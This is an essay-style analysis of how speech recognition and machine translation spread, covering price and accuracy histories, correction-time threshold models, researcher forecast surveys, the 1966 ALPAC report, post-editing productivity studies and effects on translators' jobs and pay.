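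Testers also tend to ignore errors in capitalization and punctuation, which a person dictating an email has to fix. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on messages that one person read aloud in a quiet room. Word error rates ranged from 3.9% to 13.6%, or from 8.8% to 22.8% when capitalization and punctuation counted.

### Price, accuracy and use since 1991

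Hospitals were among the first customers. *Speech's Price War*, an article by two consultants in Speech Technology Magazine from about 1996, says that in 1991 Kurzweil sold a dictation system for radiology and emergency medicine for $20,000 to $30,000, including the computer. Its competitor Dragon Systems charged about $10,000 without one. Faster processors then made special hardware unnecessary and the sellers undercut each other, until starter versions cost less than $100. Prices fell about 99% in five or six years, though some of the cheap versions had smaller vocabularies. Sales rose, but the article says they had "not by any means gone wild".

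Users of these programs had to pause after every word. *Do Not Replace the Keyboard and Mouse*, a guide for software developers, gave a top speed of 50 words a minute for such dictation and 70 or more for touch typing, and concluded that touch typists would not use the programs. The consultants thought people were waiting for software that could follow continuous speech.

In 1997 Dragon released NaturallySpeaking and IBM announced ViaVoice at $199 (Speech Technology Magazine, *Dictation Products Break Through With More on the Horizon*). A reviewer in the same magazine's *The Verdict is in for Continuous Speech* expected such programs to "change the entire process of writing". Hershman's *Speak Naturally* (1997) put the accuracy of dictation software at around 95% once it had adapted to its user. But Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (2007) reported that the first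 NaturallySpeaking was only about 75% accurate after 45 minutes of training, and that reaching 95% took ten more years.

Telephone systems needed to recognise far fewer words. According to a timeline published by the vendor Dragon Medical Transcription, the broker Charles Schwab introduced a system in 1996 that gave callers share prices and was 95% accurate.

Later products brought speech recognition to people who had not set out to buy it. Apple launched the phone assistant Siri in 2011, and smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo followed, a development that Moore and Marxer (2023) call a surprise in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*. OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 as an open model, which anyone can download and run. By 2026 developers could also buy transcription by the minute. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* costs the equivalent of 27 cents an hour for recordings, and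 Microsoft AI announced a temporary price of 10 cents an hour in *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026).

Live transcription, which dictation tools and voice agents need, costs more than transcribing recordings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found prices of $2 to $17 per thousand minutes in June. The cheapest system had an error rate of 11.9%, and one at $6.50 had 3.6%. For recordings, the best system in Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) had an error rate of 2.3%. Use is harder to establish than price. Wispr claims in *Canto* (2026) that its dictation app has millions of users. Older evidence comes mostly from small studies, *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2017) and *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley,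 Casiez and Vogel, 2020).

| Date | Product | Price | Accuracy | Evidence of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Medical dictation | $20,000–30,000 with computer | No figure | Hospitals | Speech Technology Magazine |
| 1996 | Share prices by phone | Paid by the broker | 95% | Up to 50,000 requests a day | Dragon Medical Transcription |
| 1997 | Continuous dictation on a PC | $199 (ViaVoice) | About 75% (NaturallySpeaking) | In one study, seven of eight new users gave up after six months | Speech Technology Magazine, Live Science, Ruan and colleagues |
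| From 2011 | Phone assistants and dictation | Included with the phone | No comparable figure | In 2020, 4 of 28 people in one study dictated at least weekly | Foley and colleagues |
| From the mid-2010s | Smart speakers | Included with the speaker | No comparable figure | In 2021, researchers expected voice recognition to be common at home by 2022 | Moore and Marxer |
| From 2022 | Whisper, an open model | Free, apart from computing | About 92% in a 2026 test | No figure | Mansoor and colleagues |
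| 2026 | Live transcription | $0.12–1.02 an hour | About 88–96% | "Millions" of users of one app | Artificial Analysis, Wispr |
| 2026 | Transcription of recordings | From $0.10 an hour | 97.7% for the best system tested | No figure | Microsoft AI, Artificial Analysis |

The accuracy figures come from different tests and different kinds of speech, so the table shows only a rough trend. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison among research systems, whose error rates fell from 20–30% in 2005 to about 4.4%. The best current system has an error rate of about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

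### Correction time and the quality threshold

Someone dictating a letter saves time only if speaking and correcting it takes less time than typing it. Let T be typing speed and S speaking speed, in words a minute, r the seconds spent checking each word, and c the seconds needed to correct each error. The highest error rate at which dictation saves time is

E = (60/T − 60/S − r) / c

Someone who types 40 words a minute takes 1.5 seconds per word. Speaking at 120 words a minute takes half a second per word, and reading the result at 240 words a minute takes another quarter-second. That leaves 0.75 seconds per word for corrections. If each correction takes ten seconds, dictation is faster as long as fewer than 7.5% of words are wrong.

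| Typing speed (words a minute) | Highest error rate if a correction takes 10 seconds | Highest error rate if it takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 70 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Someone who types 80 words a minute gains nothing even from perfect speech recognition. The quality threshold therefore varies widely between users, and it is often highest for the people who write most at work, because many of them type fast.

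A correction time of thirty seconds fits the early evidence. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, asked twelve people who were new to speech recognition to dictate paragraphs of about 90 words with commercial software. Dictation took 53 seconds on average and correction took 544, so the speed including corrections was about ten words a minute. If one word in five was wrong, each correction took about 30 seconds. Correcting by voice alone took the longest, at 1,029 seconds, because the software often mistook commands for dictation, which created new errors. These figures overstate the problem for office workers because Larson and Mowatt deliberately used a microphone that caused more errors. They also left out the ordinary keyboard because earlier research had shown it was the best correction tool for most people.

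In a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues, people copied text at 32.5 correct words a minute by keyboard, 13.6 with unfamiliar dictation software and 25.1 after weeks of practice with it. If the software was 95% accurate, the practised users spent about 33 seconds on each error. At that speed of correction, dictation would have matched the keyboard only with an error rate of about 3%. A forecast based on accuracy alone would have missed the time per correction, which also had to fall.

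Phones reduced the disadvantage of dictation, since their keyboards are slow and users can tap a wrong word to correct it. Ruan and colleagues had 48 students copy short phrases in a quiet room, half in English and half in Mandarin. In English the students entered 153 words a minute by speech and 52 by keyboard. Foley and colleagues thought copying was a poor guide to real messages, so they also asked people to make up sentences about sets of pictures. Speech took 45% less time than typing when people copied text, but only 29% less when they composed it. When composing, people prepared for 11 seconds before speaking and 5 seconds before typing. They found speech less demanding physically, but not overall.

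The same reasoning applies to recordings, where a business cares about the cost per accepted result. An hour of speech at 120 words a minute contains 7,200 words. If 5% of them are wrong and each error takes ten seconds to correct, correction takes an hour and costs $30 at a wage of $30 an hour. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 2.3% saves about $16 per hour of speech, while reducing the software's price from $1 an hour to 10 cents saves 90 cents.

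Accurate transcription may still not produce the text the user wanted. Mansoor and colleagues found that what their speaker said differed from what the speaker meant to say by 4.2% of words, including repetitions and changes of mind. Systems from Google and ElevenLabs had settings that removed these. With Google's setting on, errors measured against the intended message fell from 6.9% to 3.9%. In *StepWrite* (2025), people made an average of 7.6 edits to a message they had dictated conventionally, significantly more than with two AI tools that helped them write by speaking.

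Users also seem willing to let software change their words. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2026) found that 20 participants preferred seeing an AI-written summary of their speech to seeing the plain transcript, even though the summary contained unfamiliar wording. Software like this can meet a user's quality threshold without recognising individual words any better.

### Five surveys of speech researchers

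Every six years since 1997, organisers have surveyed researchers at a workshop on speech recognition run by the engineering association IEEE. Respondents give the year when they expect statements such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive" to come true, or answer "never". Moore and Marxer compiled the results of all five surveys. The organisers decided not to publish the 1997 results at first, because such negative forecasts might have put off funders.

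The overall median below covers the twelve statements that appeared in every survey. The other columns cover individual statements.

| Survey | Respondents | Overall median | "Never" answers | Most new PCs have dictation | Machines match the average human transcriber | Most text comes from speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 17% | 2000 | 2020 | Not asked |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 22% | 2010 | 2030 | 2100 |
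| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 28% | 2015 | 2035 | Never |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 17% | 2016 | 2030 | 2050 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 2% | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |

Between 1997 and 2009 the median date moved 18 years later, so respondents in 2009 expected a longer wait than those in 1997. By 2021 the median date was nine years away. The paper gives a gap of three years for the 1997 answer on captions, but the median date of 2010 was thirteen years away. The 2021 result comes from 21 people, who may have been unusually interested in the question. Respondents also tended to choose round numbers such as 2050.

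These researchers knew the technology well, yet their 1997 dates for everyday products were often far too early. They expected voice recognition to be common at home by 2007, but the median forecast in 2021 was 2022. They also expected automatic airline booking by telephone to be normal by 2007. In 2015 the median forecast was 2032, and 41% of respondents said it would never happen. Moore and Marxer's earlier *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016) explains that respondents thought websites were easier for this task. A user's gain from a technology depends on how good the best alternative is, and here the alternative had improved.

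By 2021, the median respondent believed that most new PCs had included dictation since 2020, but the median forecast for when most text would be produced by speech was 2050. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose company had sold the $20,000 system to hospitals, had predicted that this would happen by 2009. Manufacturers can add dictation to computers at little cost, so it can be widely available without being widely used.

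The same difference appears among phone users. All 28 participants in Foley's experiment owned a smartphone, and dictation cost them nothing extra. Ten had never used it, nine had tried it once or twice, five used it monthly, and four used it daily or weekly. If trying dictation once counts as adoption, 64% had adopted it, but only 14% used it at least weekly. The sample was small and its average age was 25, so the percentages may not hold for phone users in general. In the 2015 survey, many respondents expected that speech technology might become available but go unused where other interfaces performed better or offered more privacy.

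### Had machines matched people by 2016?

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls. Microsoft's researchers estimated human error by adding the test calls to the recordings that a commercial vendor transcribed for the company every week. One transcriber typed out each recording and another corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers, and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives.

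IBM researchers doubted these figures because an earlier estimate of human error was about 4%, although on different calls. After commissioning their own transcriptions, they concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that machines could match people on Switchboard but had not yet done so, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". Most of the available training data resembled Switchboard, so the machines had less training on family conversations like those in CallHome. Microsoft compared its system with ordinary professional transcription and IBM used more careful transcription, so they could both be right.

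The reference transcript is also uncertain. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objectively correct transcript apart from one that people have made. When Artificial Analysis corrected the reference transcripts for two public tests, the systems' average error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on parliamentary speeches and 5.6 points on company earnings calls. Both drops were larger than the gap between 4% and 5.9% over which Microsoft and IBM disagreed.

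Later tests suggest that whether software transcribes speech as well as people depends on the recording. In *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019), the machine left out 2.3% of words and people left out less than 1%. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), automatic transcripts of American religious radio differed from human ones by 5.14%, while two people transcribing the same clips differed by 2.57%. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people and software tried to make out licence plate numbers on damaged radio recordings. People always did better than Google's system, but a system based on Whisper beat them on one type of radio encoding when the interruptions were short.

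The researchers whose median forecast in 2021 was 2030 were therefore not ignoring Microsoft's result. The survey statement named no particular recordings, and they were probably thinking of speech in general. Their date still looks reasonable for difficult recordings but is probably too late for clear English, on which the best systems now have an error rate of about 2%.

Software could also match human accuracy on one test without meeting users' own thresholds. Wade Roush, an audio producer who used automatic transcripts every day, wrote in Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* in 2020 that correcting a transcript with 94% accuracy could take almost as long as typing it from scratch. Microsoft's system had that accuracy in 2016. People have an error rate of about 6% on fragments of casual phone calls, but Roush's readers expected a nearly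 perfect transcript of a podcast.

### Uses that crossed at different dates

Telephone menus reached their quality threshold early because callers could say only a few things. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a sceptical blog post from around 2010 by the programmer Jeff Atwood, notes that systems recognised spoken digits with close to 100% accuracy, while accuracy on unrestricted speech stayed at about 80% between 2001 and 2006. A high volume of calls could also justify the cost of a system, as it did at Schwab, which handled up to 50,000 requests a day. Other companies were slower to adopt them. The median date by which most automated phone lines would accept speech was 2002 in the 1997 survey and 2021 in the 2021 survey. Since then, some businesses have begun using voice agents that can hold a conversation, which Artificial Analysis describes as one of the fastest-growing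 uses of transcription.

Medical dictation is the best example of high-value users crossing the adoption threshold first. Doctors already dictated their reports, and hospitals paid people to type them. Radiologists also use a specialised vocabulary, which makes recognition easier. When general dictation programs cost less than $100, IBM still charged about $5,000 for software that handled only X-ray reports, and the full system cost $10,000 to $20,000. In a later price list in Computerworld, Dragon's products ranged from $49 for a basic consumer version to $995 for the medical or legal one. These prices are evidence that sellers expected doctors to gain far more than consumers, as a threshold model would predict, but they do not show how much medical typing the software replaced.

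Captions have at least two thresholds. For an online video that would otherwise have no captions, even poor automatic captions may help, and they cost the uploader nothing. Their quality was poor at first. When Atwood tried YouTube's automatic captions on a physics lecture, they turned "light exerts force on matter" into "like the search for some matter". The threshold is much stricter for a broadcaster replacing a skilled human captioner and for deaf viewers who rely on the text. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), people worked together to correct the automatic captions of a live video. Their corrections could improve accuracy enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers to rate the captions as understandable, but the editing was demanding. Errors can also affect the speaker. In an experiment reported in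 *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026), viewers gave speakers and their talks lower ratings when the subtitles contained mistakes, whatever the speaker's accent.

Court and parliamentary transcripts have an even stricter threshold because people rely on them as a record. In each of the last three surveys, the median date for automatic transcription of public proceedings was 2030.

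Office dictation has been the slowest use of speech recognition to spread, even though it has the most potential users. Most office workers already type well, and people nearby can hear what they dictate. In *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer*, Ghoshal (2026) imagines an open-plan office where AI dictation has replaced the sound of typing. Whispering would make dictation more private, but whispered speech is harder to recognise. Accuracy on normal speech also does not always predict accuracy on whispers. Mansoor and colleagues measured error rates of 7.4% for Zoom's system and 7.3% for OpenAI's on normal speech, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered speech.

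### What forecasts would have got right

Few people other than doctors adopted dictation in the years after 1997, although the software cost $199, only a few days' pay for many office workers. A forecast based only on price would have been right that the software would soon cost little enough to include with every computer and that doctors would be among the first users, but wrong that office workers would adopt it within a few years.

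Including accuracy would have improved the forecast, but not enough to give a reliable date. Suppose the forecaster had known that the error rate would fall steadily from 25% in 1997 to 5% in 2007, as Live Science's figures imply. Someone who types 40 words a minute and needs ten seconds per correction would reach the threshold at the end of 2004. With 30 seconds per correction, the date would be about 2011. The calculation also leaves out privacy and the difficulty of composing aloud, so even 2011 may have been too early for many people.

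By 2009, error rates on unrestricted speech had barely changed for years, and a forecaster extending that trend would have concluded that good general dictation might never arrive. More than half of the researchers surveyed that year said that most text would never be produced by speech. Their forecast was too pessimistic about capability, since neural networks soon reduced error rates sharply, but it was much more accurate about use over the following decade. In 2010, by contrast, the journalist Matt Thompson predicted that automatic transcription would soon become "fast, free, and decent". By 2020 it was fast and cheap, but Roush still did not consider it decent.

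By 2016 a forecaster had much better reasons for optimism, including Microsoft's parity claim and an experiment in which speaking was almost three times as fast as typing on a phone keyboard. A forecast of cheap and accurate transcripts would have been right, although Roush's complaint shows that they took more than four years to arrive. Expecting people to stop typing would have been a mistake. In both 2015 and 2021, the researchers' median forecast was that most text would come from speech by 2050.

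Dictation has since become much easier to use. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* describes Android dictation that removes filler words and a plan to offer voice typing in any text box in Chrome. Mehta (2026) reports in *Granola and Wispr are fighting for your Fn key* that the meeting-notes app Granola added dictation in October 2026, and that one customer promptly cancelled a Wispr subscription. Much of this improvement comes from language models that tidy up what people say, and a forecaster in 2016 would not have expected it from the price of transcription or the word error rate.

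## Machine translation

Translation is easier to study than dictation because customers buy it by the word and agencies often time their translators. Researchers have compared its cost with and without machines since the 1960s. Free machine translation has been available on the web since 1997, so there is a long record of how a rough, free substitute affects paid work.

### The 1966 comparison

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research on machine translation and wanted advice on whether to continue. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, gave its advice in *Language and Machines* (1966).

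Government agencies at the time paid from $9 to $66 per 1,000 words for translation. ALPAC imagined an agency whose 50 analysts needed 11 million words of Russian a year, and estimated the cost of several ways to supply that text in English.

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
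| A government service using part-time specialists | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output that translators correct | Fair | $400,000 |
| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | Just over $80,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Corrected machine output cost two thirds more than the cheapest human translation service, was no better and took longer. At the Air Force's translation centre, the average document took 109 days by machine, while outside contractors took about 75 days for a document of typical length.

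Unedited output was much cheaper, but ALPAC also counted the time of the analysts, who took about twice as long to read it. Its formula for the saving on 1,000 words was

S = C_H − C_M − W·N·(T_M − T_H)

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The human version cost $21.60 and the machine version $7.63. Readers cost $10 an hour, and each needed 0.08 hours more for the machine version, which added 80 cents per reader. Machine translation therefore saved $13.17 on a text with one reader but cost more than human translation on any text with 18 or more. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations.

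This is a threshold model in which texts differ by their number of readers. By its inputs, the machine's price mattered little. A free machine would have raised the break-even point only from 17 readers to 27, while halving the extra reading time would have raised it to about 35.

ALPAC also tested whether machine drafts helped translators. It sent 23 of them two excerpts from a Russian book on cybernetics, one to translate and one with a machine translation to correct. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when correcting, and the four slowest produced 37% more. The test was small and the translators timed themselves, but later experiments have found the same pattern among fast and slow translators.

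The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text. Pierce still asked for up to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language, but according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

### Texts that crossed early

In a footnote, ALPAC acknowledged that machines had already translated simple or selected texts very well, and called this "of no practical and limited theoretical significance". But translating simple text became one of the first practical uses of machine translation. In the late 1970s the Canadian government began translating weather bulletins from English into French with a program called METEO. Forecasters write the bulletins in set phrases with a small vocabulary. Speed matters more than style because a bulletin is useless a day later.

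The European Commission, which works in many languages, adopted machine translation early. It bought a system in 1976, and its staff used the output mostly as rough drafts or to find out what a document was about. An official who only needs to know whether a report is relevant has a much lower quality threshold than one who has to publish it.

The public was next to adopt machine translation. Babel Fish offered free translation on the web from 1997, followed by Google Translate in 2006 and its phone app in 2010, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*. ALPAC's formula strongly favours the machine for this use, because someone who translates a web page is usually the only reader of the translation.

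In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical system, which pieced sentences together from short phrases, with a neural network that processed whole sentences. Quality improved a great deal, but not enough for every reader. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, published by Translated, a translation company that develops its own software, reports that the company's machine output had about 50 errors per 1,000 words in 2022. One review by a top translator reduced that to about 10, and a second review to 5. By these figures, machine output alone met the quality threshold of a customer who could accept 50 errors, but a customer who needed 10 or fewer still had to pay a person.

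Legal translation is the usual example of work with a stricter quality threshold. In 2023, a Spanish translator said in Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* that ChatGPT would translate a legal "trust" as *confianza*, which means trust in someone. She said the term had 20 or 30 possible translations, depending on the law and the document. Courts and government offices also require an expert's signature on some of these documents, even if the draft is accurate.

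Language models can now do part of the reviewer's job. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes how the AI company Cohere trained a translation model to repair drafts, with or without the errors already marked. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 4 edited drafts by human translators. The estimated error score (lower is better) fell from 2.48 to 2.05 for English into Chinese, but only from 1.34 to 1.31 for English into German. A weaker model made the drafts worse in both languages. These scores were produced by a program, so they are weaker evidence than the judgement of professional readers.

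### When correcting a draft pays

Most professional use of machine translation has been post-editing, in which a program produces a draft and a translator corrects it. As with dictation, post-editing saves time only if checking and correcting the draft takes less time than translating by hand.

Someone who translates 500 words an hour spends 7.2 seconds on each word. If reading the original and the machine draft together takes 2.5 seconds a word, and each correction takes 30 seconds, post-editing saves time when fewer than (7.2 − 2.5)/30, or about 16%, of the words need correcting. For someone who translates 1,000 words an hour, the limit is about 4%, so faster translators need a better draft before post-editing saves them time.

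Translators may not gain from post-editing, because agencies pay less per word for it. An analyst at the market research firm CSA told Understanding AI that the service typically cost about 60% as much as ordinary translation. The table assumes that the translator used to earn 10 cents a word, or $50 an hour, and that the agency cuts the per-word rate to 60% or 50% of its previous level.

| Words needing correction | Words per hour | Hourly pay at 6 cents a word | Hourly pay at 5 cents a word |
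|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 424 | $25 | $21 |
| 10% | 655 | $39 | $33 |
| 5% | 900 | $54 | $45 |
| None | 1,440 | $86 | $72 |

At 6 cents a word, the translator has to post-edit 833 words an hour to earn as much as before, which is possible only if no more than about 6% of the words need correcting. If between 6% and 16% need correcting, post-editing saves time but lowers the translator's income. The agency saves 40% in every row, even the first, where post-editing takes longer than translating from scratch. The agency can therefore reach its threshold for adoption well before the translator does, provided it can find people who will accept the rate.

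Some translators seem willing to post-edit for lower pay. In ALPAC's test, 11 of the 20 translators who answered the question said they would do so regularly, though only one of the 11 would have kept the same hourly income. More recent pay cuts have been steeper than those in the table. A Czech subtitle translator interviewed for the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* said a big agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation and paid $1.50 for post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to keep the same income.

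### Measured gains

Neural systems have helped translators much more than the machine drafts of the 1960s did, but the gains vary widely. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared post-editing with the usual method of bank translators, who already had a translation memory, a database that suggests earlier translations of similar sentences. Post-editing made German-to-French translators 60% faster but German-to-Italian translators only 9% faster. Expert raters gave similar marks to the translations produced by each method. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), the average gain was 172%, but one participant slowed down by 7% and another sped up by 410%.

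Terribile (2023) analysed the largest set of records in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, covering 90 million words of work by 879 linguists for the agency TranslateMedia between 2019 and 2021. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or without help, and had other professionals grade the results.

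| Source | Work | From scratch | With machine help | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC | Russian to English | 522 words an hour | 522 | None |
| *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* | German to French | 585 words an hour | 934 | +60% |
| Same | German to Italian | 453 words an hour | 495 | +9% |
| *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* | English to Hindi | 359 words an hour | 979 | +172% |
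| Terribile | 11 language pairs, mostly marketing | 330–820 words an hour (middle half of jobs) | 530–1,440 | +66% on average |
| Merali | English to Spanish, Hindi or Arabic | 10 minutes a task | 6.9 minutes | +45% |

Terribile's average speed gain from post-editing combines very different results, from a gain of 130% for English to French to a loss of 7% for English to Swedish, which was measured on a million post-edited words. For Polish, post-editing was 18% faster with outliers included and 4% slower without them. The overall gain probably overstates how much machine translation helped, because the agency chose which texts to post-edit and tended to choose well-structured, repetitive ones. The software also stopped timing after two minutes without activity, so it missed longer spells of research.

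She also found that how much a translator changed did not correlate strongly with how long the work took. Some agencies pay by the number of edits, but finding an error can take longer than fixing it. In the Hindi experiment, the people who accepted the most sentences unchanged sped up the most. They may have received better drafts or checked less carefully.

Merali's experiment avoids the selection problem, although the texts were short and the participants came from online freelance platforms. Translators with a model finished 31% sooner, and their average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71 out of 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Models trained with ten times more computing power cut the time by another 12%. The reduction was 21% for the slower half of translators and 5% for the faster half, similar to the pattern in 1966.

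Translators often say post-editing is slower than translating, but they are sometimes wrong. In *Perception vs. reality*, 20 media professionals thought it was slower in all four language directions tested, but it was faster in two. Post-editing may still take more effort even when it doesn't take more time. One translator told the Financial Times that thorough checking was two or three times harder than ordinary translation, because it meant examining both texts at once.

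### A vendor's forecast of parity

In 2022 the translation company Translated used its records to forecast when machine translation would be as good as human translation. It measured "time to edit", the seconds per word that a professional spends checking and correcting a machine's suggestion, across more than two billion suggestions and 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), the average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds, and Translated forecast that it would reach 1 second in around five years. Translated chose 1 second because its top translators take about that long per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

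Translated, which made this forecast, sells machine translation, but its measure is closer to users' needs than the usual benchmark scores, and it described its method. It included only six large languages with plenty of training data and left out sentences that took more than ten seconds a word. Both choices make the machine look better than it would across all work. Leaving out big customers' jobs, where its systems did best, and sentences that needed no edits makes the machine look worse. As machines improve, more sentences need no edits, so the average increasingly reflects the harder ones.

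Translated's pool of translators was also faster than translators elsewhere. In Terribile's records, the middle half of post-editing jobs took between 2.5 and 6.8 seconds a word, while Translated's trend line at the time was roughly 2.5. Editing time can fall for reasons unrelated to the machine drafts. Several translators told the Financial Times that lower pay per word forces them to hurry. Translated argued that this could not matter much because the error rate of finished translations had barely changed.

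The straight line is the weakest part of the forecast. If it continued, editing would take no time by about 2033, so the decline has to slow at some point. If editing time instead fell by the same percentage each year, the two published figures imply that it would reach one second in about 2032, rather than 2027 or 2028. If it approached one second ever more slowly, it would never get there. *The path to signularity is not linear* (misspelled in the original), by Logrus Global, a competing translation company, argued for a slowing curve of this kind because each improvement in quality requires far more computing power than the one before.

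Other research gives some support to the slower curves. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), more than 30 professionals edited drafts from 11 translation engines, and time savings levelled off quickly among the better engines. *DivEMT* (2022) compared six languages and found that moving from a mediocre engine to a good one still saved meaningful time in most of them. Merali's result also implies a percentage fall. If computing power grows 5,000-fold in six years, as in the projection he cites, and each tenfold increase saves 12% of a translator's time, then that time falls about 8% a year. At that rate, it would fall from 2 seconds at the start of 2023 to 1 second in 2031. This is only a rough check, because his experiment timed whole tasks.

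The forecast date is still a year or more away, and Translated does not appear to have published a later figure that would show whether editing time has kept to the trend. The same announcement also forecast demand, which is easier to test. Translated expected at least ten times as many requests for professional translation "soon", along with a hundredfold increase in machine translation, but demand for professionals has fallen.

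Checking a machine translation would still cost money at one second per word. At $50 an hour, checking 1,000 words with no errors would take 17 minutes and cost about $14, compared with $100 for translating them from scratch at 500 words an hour. The customer can save that $14 only by deciding that nobody needs to check. *CHORUS* (2026), which describes an AI system for professional translators, cites accountability as a reason to keep them in charge of the result. A lower error rate doesn't settle who is responsible for the remaining errors.

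### Translators' jobs and pay

For years, free machine translation did not visibly reduce the number of translators. According to Understanding AI, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 58,400 translators and interpreters in 2010 and 69,400 in 2021, a rise of 19%, although their median pay fell by 8% after inflation. CSA estimated that worldwide revenue from language services grew 23% in real terms between 2012 and 2022. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that the predicted collapse of translators' jobs still had not happened.

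Cheaper translation can preserve jobs if customers order enough of it. When post-editing makes translators 66% faster, customers must order 66% more words to keep the same number of translators busy. Many customers spent their savings on translating more documents. Employment might have risen faster without machine translation, so its growth doesn't show that the technology had no effect.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) compared the growth in translators' jobs after 2010, when the Google Translate app appeared, with local use of the service in 695 local labour markets in the United States. They estimated use from Google searches. Jobs grew more slowly where use was higher. Growth was about 0.7 percentage points lower for a 1% increase in use, according to a summary of the research in Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025). Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translators' jobs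 would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

Places where people search more for Google Translate might differ in other ways that affect translators, such as the number of recent immigrants. To deal with this, the economists used an instrumental variable, meaning something that should affect translators' jobs only by changing the use of Google Translate. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the effect where it should not exist. Both supported their result.

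wxrks, a translation software vendor, objected on its blog that searches are a poor measure of use. Ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, whereas the companies that buy most translation go through agencies and procurement departments. The objection has some force. But random errors in a measure of use usually make its effect look smaller, so they would not by themselves produce a negative result. A more serious difficulty is that translators often work for clients in other cities, so a company that stops buying translation in Houston may cost someone in Ohio their income. The direction of the effect is more credible than the figure of 28,000.

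An OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, seemed to contradict this finding. It tracked online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements, according to *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), an announcement by Lightcast, which supplied the data. The two findings are compatible because the OECD study followed totals, which can keep rising while growth slows in the places that use machine translation most. It also covered only advertised jobs, and much of the profession works freelance.

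The effect appeared earlier among freelancers. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* used Google's introduction of neural translation as a natural experiment on a large freelancing platform. The number of translation jobs fell considerably in the languages that the new system covered, and it fell more for standard texts than for creative ones. This design is better than a comparison of cities in one respect, because Google's choice of languages shows which translators faced competition from the system and when.

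The latest figures are worse for employees too. The Financial Times reported that by 2026 translators' share of all US jobs was almost 20% below its peak, with most of the fall in the previous five years. Their typical pay was consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT launched. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing work, and less experienced people have taken their place. Some companies have started to drop the human check altogether.

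Translators' pay relative to the average peaked around 2010, more than ten years before the number of translation jobs fell. A forecaster who watched only employment would have noticed the technology's effect very late.

### Translation that nobody would have bought

ALPAC rejected the idea that the United States needed more translation. One free translation programme had five times as many requests as it could meet, but the committee discounted them because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". It counted fewer than 5,000 translators in an "already economically depressed industry", and saw little point in mechanising such a small business.

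That reasoning was sensible for a government paying $20 per 1,000 words, but it left out texts that people would translate only if it were free, such as a restaurant menu or a stranger's comment. A threshold model calibrated on professional translation excludes these users because each translation is worth far less to them than a translator charges.

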